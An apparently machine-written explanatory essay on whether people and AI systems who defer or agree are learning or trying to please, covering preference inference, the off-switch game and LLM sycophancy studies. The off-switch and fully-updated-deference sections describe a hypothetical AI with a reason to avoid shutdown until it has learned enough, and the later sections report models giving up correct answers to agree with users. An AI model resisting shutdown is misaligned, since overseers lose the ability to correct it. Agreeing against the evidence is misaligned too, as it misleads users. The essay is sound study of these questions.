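Caution can also fail when the set of possible values is very large. Where errors are hidden, the ratings fit values that make ordinary success terrible and hidden errors wonderful, as well as the reverse. A system that insisted on an acceptable result under all these values might never install anything. Assuming that raters don't prefer errors to be hidden would help a great deal, because ordinary success would then be worth at least as much as the average that the ratings reveal. Armstrong and Mindermann thought a modest normative assumption of this kind was needed to infer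 people's preferences. Lang and colleagues leave to future work the question of how a system should act conservatively when several sets of values remain.

### Which predictions survive?

Even when an observer can't identify the investor's regard weight, some counterfactual predictions are the same for every weight that fits her past choices.

| What happens next | Pure learner names | k = 0.2 and λ = 0.2 | Pure matcher names |
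|---|---|---|---|
| Her friend names 22 instead of 16 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| She learns that the share will be worth 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| She learns that the share will be worth 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

If only her friend's figure changes, all three investors respond the same way, because their observed weight is the same. They also agree if her friend's figure turns out to be correct, since being right then also means being close to him. They differ when the truth and her friend's figure are far apart, but even then the observer can predict that she will name a figure between 10 and 12.

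A system can be very useful without identifying what people want. Rawat and Rust describe a study that learned drivers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. For recommending routes, it may not matter whether drivers use a main road because they like company or because they think other drivers know the fastest way. It could matter a lot if someone used the model to predict the effects of a new road. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn that a reward function that reproduces current journeys may still give unreliable predictions about a toll or a road closure. A flexible reward function can also reflect facts that have nothing to do with preferences, such as a route having been unavailable.

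Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can predict in the reverse case, knowing an AI system's goal but not its beliefs. They assume the system has correct beliefs about what its actions do in a familiar environment and chooses the action it expects to work best. They then ask which actions the observer can rule out when something in the environment changes.

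In their example, a medical system chooses between treatments A and B. Forty percent of patients have good blood pressure. All of them would do well on A and half of them would do well on B, so choosing A for this group adds 0.2 to the overall success rate. If a second drug then gives everyone good blood pressure, the system has no data on how the other 60 percent would respond to either treatment with good blood pressure. It might predict that all of them would do well on A and none on B, or the opposite, so A's estimated advantage could be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The observer therefore can't rule out either treatment.

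Suppose instead that 80 percent of patients had started with good blood pressure, and that A's advantage among them had added 0.3 to the overall success rate. With only 20 percent of patients' responses unknown, A's overall advantage would be between 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the observer could be sure that the system would not choose B. In such an example, an observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's known advantage is larger than the share of patients whose response is unknown. Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits are exact. When the condition fails, some set of beliefs that fits all the system's past behaviour would lead it to choose the treatment in question.

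They also report that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system believes its decisions are fair or harmful. All these limits apply even though the observer knows the system's goal. With people, an observer usually has to infer the goal as well, which can only widen the range of possible predictions.

### Should a wish to conform count?

Suppose the assistant somehow establishes that the investor's regard weight is exactly 0.5. It still has to decide whether to help her stay close to her friend. That depends on what is good for her, or for people generally, which no amount of data on her choices can settle. Recommendation researchers have taken different positions, mostly without much argument. Zhao and colleagues call conformity "harmful" and remove it from their recommendations, whereas Zheng and colleagues keep it in the final score because they aim to predict what people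 will click.

The case for counting the wish to match is that the matcher is worse off by 6 if the assistant gives her 10. Many ordinary pleasures depend on other people. Some of the Brazilian investors wanted to talk about the asset with their friend, and people watch a television series partly because their friends do. A wish for company can be as much a person's own as a taste for thrillers, though Zhao and colleagues describe conformity as a departure from a user's true preference. A system that ignores that wish replaces the person's view of what she should want with its designers' view.

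One objection is that people often conform out of fear and may wish they didn't. An investor who buys to avoid looking timid might welcome an assistant that helped her stop worrying about how she looks. This seems right in some cases, but the assistant should find out what she thinks of her motive before disregarding it. The objection also doesn't apply to people who enjoy sharing things.

Conformity also affects other people. If the investor knows that the share is worth 10 but names 12, she will mislead anyone who relies on her figure as evidence. And if many people conform to a norm that few of them like, a system that helps each of them fit in will help preserve the norm. The students who drank less after learning what their classmates really thought about drinking may have been conforming to such a norm.

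Counting conformity can also give the majority's tastes extra weight. Suppose a system chooses a film for five friends. Three would enjoy film A by 1 point each, and two would enjoy film B by 3 points each, so B is better by 6 points to 3. Now suppose each friend also gains 1 point for every other friend whose favourite they watch. This adds 12 points to A and 8 to B, so A wins by 15 to 14. If the friends really do enjoy pleasing one another this much, A may be the right choice. But the two who love B lose because the system counted the majority's preference twice, once directly and again through everyone's wish to go along with it. This objection matters more for a system that decides for a group than for one that advises a single person.

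An assistant can sometimes serve a wish to conform without leaving people with worse choices. If the investor's friend also learns that the share is worth 10, and each wants to be near the other with a regard weight of 0.5, they will both settle on 10. Their choices are then correct and match, so her loss is 0, compared with 12 when only she knew. An assistant that understood her motive could suggest that she tell him what the share is worth.

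It seems best to count a person's wish to conform unless they would rather not have it or serving it would seriously harm others. A recommendation service could let a user choose between a list based on her own tastes and a list of what her friends are watching.

Even if we decide not to count conformity, we still need to know why people follow others. Suppose nobody yet knows what the share will be worth, and the assistant removes her friend's influence on principle and enters 10. If she is a pure learner, her best estimate is 12, and the assistant has discarded useful evidence to correct for a desire to conform that she never had.

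## When an AI system defers or agrees, is it learning or trying to please?

The investor's assistant could avoid this mistake by asking her before changing her figure. It might ask to learn what she wants, or because its designers made it value deferring to her for its own sake. Both explanations predict that it will ask, so anyone watching the assistant has the same problem the assistant had with the investor.

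### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what she wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and she knows what the action is worth, she will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by deferring to a rational person, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

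The robot gains from waiting only because it learns from her decision. Once it is certain that the action is worth 10, waiting and acting are worth the same, so it acts if asking has even the slightest downside. A second robot, by contrast, gets a bonus of 3 units whenever it defers.

| Situation | Acting at once | Waiting, no bonus | Waiting, bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot is 60% sure, and she knows the action's value | 2 | 6 | 9 |
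| Robot is certain that the action is worth 10 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Robot is 60% sure, and she decides by tossing a coin | 2 | 1 | 4 |

If asking has a small downside, both robots wait in the first situation, but only the second robot waits in the other two. An observer can therefore tell them apart by giving the robot better information or by making the person's decision uninformative. Both tests also work on the investor and her friend.

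Real people sometimes make the wrong decision. Suppose she does so with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, and the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, which is at least one half. Waiting is then worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1), so waiting is better by

10(1 − p − e).

The robot defers to a person only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. If she errs 5 percent of the time, it stops deferring once it is more than 95 percent sure. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a version in which the person first communicates her preferences. In that version, when she is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

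Sometimes an AI system should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

### When the robot has learned enough

The robot's reason to defer disappears as it learns, which has led to an objection called fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as MIRI's response to Stuart Russell's research group. MIRI is the organisation of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Russell co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*. A longer account, *updated deference*, describes a hypothetical AI that is unsure which of three goals is right and believes that people know.

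Suppose three goals are equally likely to be the right one. The result is worth 10 if the AI pursues the right goal and 0 if it pursues a wrong one, so guessing is worth 3.3 on average. If the AI shuts down, people will pursue the right goal less efficiently, which is worth 6. Shutting down is therefore better than guessing, but the AI may also be able to watch people until it knows which goal is right and then pursue it. This is worth nearly 10, so an AI that foresees this possibility has a reason to avoid being shut down before it has learned anything.

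Designers can't fix this by making the AI believe that watching people will never reveal the right goal. The AI defers only because it thinks people's actions depend on that goal, which makes their actions evidence about it. If people instead act in ways that serve all three goals fairly well, their actions reveal little, but the AI can probably find something that serves all three better. And if nothing the AI could observe would ever reveal the right goal, people's decisions can't help it either, so it will do whatever is best on average across the three goals.

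One reply is that people lose nothing when a robot stops deferring because it has learned what they want, since they get 10 instead of 6. *updated deference* accepts this for an AI whose starting assumptions would reliably lead it to the right goal, but argues that nobody knows how to write such assumptions. Suppose people want a fourth goal that the designers left out. The AI will eventually become confident in one of its three goals, which is worth 0 to them. If someone reaches for the off switch, it will treat this as evidence for another of the three. In the 2022 essay's example, an AI is sure that people want a universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about their favourite colour.

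Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer a different reason to keep the switch. A robot that knows exactly what a person wants may still lack a fact that she knows, and so choose something she knows would be disastrous. The 40 percent chance of −10 could reflect uncertainty about the world instead of about her preferences, and the robot would gain just as much by waiting. This is a good reply for any robot that knows less than the people around it, but it doesn't help with one that can learn the facts too.

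Uncertainty about what people want isn't enough to make a robot defer, even if that uncertainty persists because choices alone often fail to identify preferences. If two reward functions predict the same decision about the off switch, that decision cannot help the robot choose between them, so the robot has no reason to wait for it.

To keep deferring however much it learns, a robot therefore seems to need something like the bonus of 3. Such a bonus is hard to design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a 2015 attempt by Soares and co-authors to adjust an agent's utility so that it would accept being switched off without otherwise changing its behaviour. At best, the agent was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Even a bonus that worked would have a drawback, since the robot with the bonus lets a coin toss decide what it does. Instead of a bonus, *updated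 deference* suggests looking for an AI that expects its own conclusions about its goal to be wrong even after it has learned all it can, but does not provide a design.

An AI system's efforts to learn what people want are also weak evidence that it cares about satisfying them. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* points out that even a permanently misaligned agent would try to learn what people want, because the knowledge is useful.

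### Changing an answer after a user disagrees

When a user disagrees with a language model's answer and the model adopts the user's answer, it may be treating the user's opinion as evidence, or it may be showing sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user regardless of the evidence. Studies mostly measure sycophancy as a pattern in the answers, which a model could show without having the motive to please that people often attribute to it.

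Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for how much a user's disagreement should change the model's confidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the model gives A an 80 percent chance, or odds of 4 to 1. The user says B. If she is right 75 percent of the time on such questions, and her errors are unrelated to the model's, her opinion favours B by 3 to 1. The odds on A fall to 4 to 3, or 57 percent, so the model should be less confident but keep its answer. If she is right 90 percent of the time, the chance of A falls to 31 percent and the model should switch.

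A model that switches for the first user has given her opinion too much weight. It may overestimate how reliable she is, or it may tend to agree with users regardless of how reliable they are. The benchmark cannot distinguish these explanations. It is also hard to apply in ordinary conversation, where nobody knows how reliable the user is.

In *BASIL* (Bayesian Assessment of Sycophancy in LLMs), Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this difficulty by comparing the effect of the user's opinion with the effect of someone else's. They asked models to estimate the probability that a conversation would end a certain way, that an action was moral, or that an action was acceptable in a given culture. The models gave one estimate with no opinion in the prompt, one after reading that a named third party believed in some outcome, and one after reading that the user believed in it.

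The study measures changes in log odds so that a few estimates that start very close to zero don't distort the results. The table converts these changes into the effect on an estimate that starts at 50 percent.

| Model | After a third party's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 57% |
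| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |

The user's opinion had a larger effect than the third party's in every model, and the differences were statistically significant. In the two small Llama models, only the user's opinion moved the estimate towards the stated outcome. GPT-4o mini responded nearly as much to the third party's opinion as to the user's, so most of the change in its estimate doesn't depend on who holds the opinion.

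The comparison separates sycophancy from learning only if the user's opinion is no better evidence than the third party's. A model might reasonably treat the user as knowing more about her own situation than a stranger called James. The third-party condition may also involve some sycophancy, as Atwell and colleagues acknowledge, because a user who mentions only one opinion may seem to favour it.

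*BASIL* also includes a Bayesian benchmark. Each model estimates how likely an outcome is before new evidence, how likely the evidence would be if the outcome occurred, and how likely it would be if the outcome did not occur. If a model answers 50, 60 and 30 percent, Bayes' rule implies that it should raise its estimate of the outcome to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.15) = 67 percent. The study compares this figure with the model's estimate after seeing the evidence, with and without the user's opinion.

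Agreeing with the user sometimes brought the models closer to the benchmark. When GPT-4o mini's estimate was too high, the user's opinion increased its typical error by about 10 percentage points. When its estimate was too low, the opinion reduced the error by about as much. A model that responds too weakly to evidence can therefore look more rational when it is more sycophantic. The benchmark also gives no weight to the user's opinion, so a reasonable response to that opinion can count as an error.

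### The same claim from an expert, or from nobody

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four much stronger models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The claim came from the user, a neutral third party or a more credible source, such as an expert or a reference work.

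The models adopted the wrong answer more often when it came from a credible source than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when told it had been right on a larger share of earlier questions. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. A strong preference for agreeing with the user would not produce this pattern. But the models followed the user more often than they followed the neutral third party, so the user seems to have some extra influence.

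This evidence favours the learning explanation, although a model can respond to reliability and still update by the wrong amount. Shapira and colleagues think sycophancy on factual questions occurs when a generally useful updating process gives too much weight to a user's unsupported claim. They do not claim that the models follow Bayes' rule.

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, removed the source. They gave six open-weight models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, questions from seven datasets. Each model answered a question, read six lines that all gave the same wrong answer, and then answered again. The table shows how often models abandoned a correct answer.

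| What the model read before answering again | Abandoned a correct answer |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| "The answer is B", six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

The wrong answer had about the same effect in a "corrupted log" (67.7 percent) as in an unattributed line, even though a model might take the unattributed line to be the user's own view, and the log entry was less likely to be anyone's opinion. Attributing the answer to numbered people made the models slightly less likely to change their answers (57.4 percent), but an observer who saw only that figure might have concluded that these models like to agree with a group.

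Hu and Qu suggest that the models treat repeated text as evidence, which would make most of the effect informational in Deutsch and Gerard's sense. If so, the models use evidence poorly. In a separate test, two models still abandoned 52 percent of their correct answers when the prompt described the source of the lines as an unrelated random string. A learner who understood this description would have ignored the lines. The models may instead be more likely to produce an answer they have just read, which would be neither learning about the question nor caring about the speaker.

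The two models also respond to the number of sources differently from a good learner. In another test, one unattributed line changed 91.6 percent of their correct answers, while one named speaker changed 51.3 percent. Six identical lines changed 74.7 percent and six different speakers changed 62.7 percent, although six people who have thought independently are far better evidence than one sentence repeated. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that ten other participants often influenced frontier models no more than five did. All the models conformed, but hardly at all when the suggested answer was far from their own.

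### Does it matter who will see the answer?

An experimenter can also change the audience but not the claim. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim had a similar effect in both conditions. They checked separately that the models understood who the audience was and could use this information where it mattered.

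This counts against the idea that the models agree to get a good reaction from the user in that conversation. But in both conditions, the models were also told that their score depended only on factual correctness, which may have reduced any tendency to please. Training on human ratings could also produce a habit of agreeing with users even when nobody will rate the answer, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

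Audiences affected models' answers in a study of questions without a correct answer. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) told six models that they were at a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple. They also told each model that it privately preferred one fruit and that the colleagues it had asked preferred the other. They then varied the social situation described in the prompt.

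| What changed in the prompt | Models that conformed more |
|---|---|
| A named ballot instead of a secret one | 4 of 6 |
| The vote would affect a performance review | 5 of 6 |
| The model would keep working with the same colleagues | 4 of 6 |
| The colleagues had seen the room | 5 of 6 |

Only the last change gives a learner a reason to rely more on the colleagues. The others leave the information about the fruit unchanged, so responses to them are evidence of something that works like social regard. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the named ballot but responded strongly to the performance review, while Llama 3.1 8B responded to none of the four changes. Llama 3.1 70B already conformed every time in the named ballot, so the prospect of working together again could not make it conform more.

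It is less clear what this regard amounts to. A language model can continue a story about an office worker who fears a bad review without having that fear, and the prompts describe that kind of story. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because although Bito and colleagues ran each condition 120 times, they used a setting for three of the models that makes the output nearly the same each time. Asking other questions, or rewording this one, would add more evidence than repeating it.

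The two studies don't necessarily conflict. In the experiment described earlier, the risk of losing money changed how much students conformed about paintings but not about factual questions. Models may likewise respond to an audience mainly when a question has no correct answer.

### Is a stated probability an independent measure?

A person's private report of what they believe can help show whether they agree with others because they learned from them or because they care about them. A model's report helps in the same way only if whatever makes the model agree does not also change the report. If training has taught the model to move all its answers towards the user's, its stated estimate will move too. An observer will then mistakenly think that the model has learned from the user, as he would with the matcher whose friend could hear her report.

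*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the best evidence for using stated probabilities. Smolin and Wilder gave models 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and others offered a bet. They then tested whether a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict the model's answers.

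It predicted them well for the most capable models. In the best of them, one stated probability provided over 90 percent of the predictive performance the researchers got from using all the other answers. Weaker models were less consistent. For example, they often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision not described as a bet. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest model.

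A model's probabilities can be consistent with its decisions without being independent of a tendency to please, since both could move equally far towards the user's opinion. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would later commit to its answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. If a tendency to please makes a model commit to the user's answer, its stated confidence may well rise too.

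*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model's stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind its actions. Suppose that, among patients to whom a model gives a 30 percent chance of disease, those it decides to test turn out to be ill more often than the rest. Its decisions must then reflect information missing from its stated probabilities. The test can therefore detect a model that reports what the user wants to hear but acts on what it has inferred. If the model's reports and actions have both shifted towards the user in the same way, the test can't detect this, because the actions contain no information beyond what is in the reports.

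Researchers can also look at the probability that a model assigns to each possible next word. Kumaran found that these probabilities, after statistical correction, were more closely tied to correctness than stated confidence was. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models' average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above these probabilities, and even further above their accuracy. But word probabilities are also closer to a choice than to a separate report of what the model believes, because they measure how likely it is to give an answer. When Hu and Qu's models abandoned a correct answer, they gave the new one an average probability of 0.92, although the wrong answer that the prompt suggested had started at only 0.06.

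Even an honest report can depend on how and when a researcher asks for it. In *BASIL*, the total effect of the user's opinion on Mistral 7B was 0.64 in log odds when the model answered once, but 0.17 when the researchers sampled five answers. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times before stating a probability. About half the variation in the probabilities for each case depended on which piece of reasoning came first. A researcher who asks for a probability before and after the user speaks should therefore repeat both measurements, or she may mistake a different line of reasoning for the user's influence.

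### Reducing sycophancy without reducing learning

Developers who try to make a model less sycophantic can easily make it more stubborn. When Shapira and colleagues included questions that the models had first answered wrongly, with suggestions that would correct them, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus is much less sycophantic by this measure, but it also adopted suggestions from credible sources only 27 percent of the time, while Sonnet adopted them 98 percent of the time. Instructing models to be less sycophantic also made them less responsive to credible sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user.

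Learning from others and trying to please them seem to depend partly on the same weights in a model. In two small open-weight models, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported agreement with the user, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and performed about as well as before on general tasks, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers searched separately for weights that supported learning from those sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Repeating the search for agreement weights with different examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85 percent, so the weights for agreement and learning are related but far from identical.

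There may still be a separate tendency to please. Bito and colleagues compared how the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B changed when the ballot was named and when colleagues were better informed. In the earlier layers, the two changes pointed in different directions. Their analysis is preliminary and concerns votes about fruit, whereas the finding about shared weights concerns factual claims. Shapira and colleagues themselves found no consistent evidence that flattering feedback and excessive validation of users' views depend on the same mechanism as factual sycophancy.

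A remedy can also narrow the gap between the user's influence and other people's mainly by making the model far more responsive to other people. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on the subset of its own estimates that best fit Bayes' rule. Before training, a third party's opinion moved a 50 percent estimate to 49 percent, and the user's opinion moved it to 76 percent. After training, the figures were 66 and 68 percent.

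*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separately measures how often a user's unsupported doubt makes a model abandon a correct answer and how often real evidence makes it correct a wrong one. It also presents the same evidence either as a reference note or as the user's own claim, which shows whether a model has learned to discount what users say even when they are right.

Developers could include a test in which the user's opinion carries no information about the answer. Suppose a model gives answer A an 80 percent chance, and the user says B. If the model is told that she is right 90 percent of the time, its estimate for A should fall to 31 percent. If it is told that she picked B by tossing a coin, its estimate should stay at 80. A model that stays at 80 in both cases is failing to learn from a reliable user, and one that falls to 31 in both is ignoring how much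 she knows. Neither result would show whether the model is trying to please her. But if its answer in the coin-toss case changes when she can see it, the change can't come from learning about the question.
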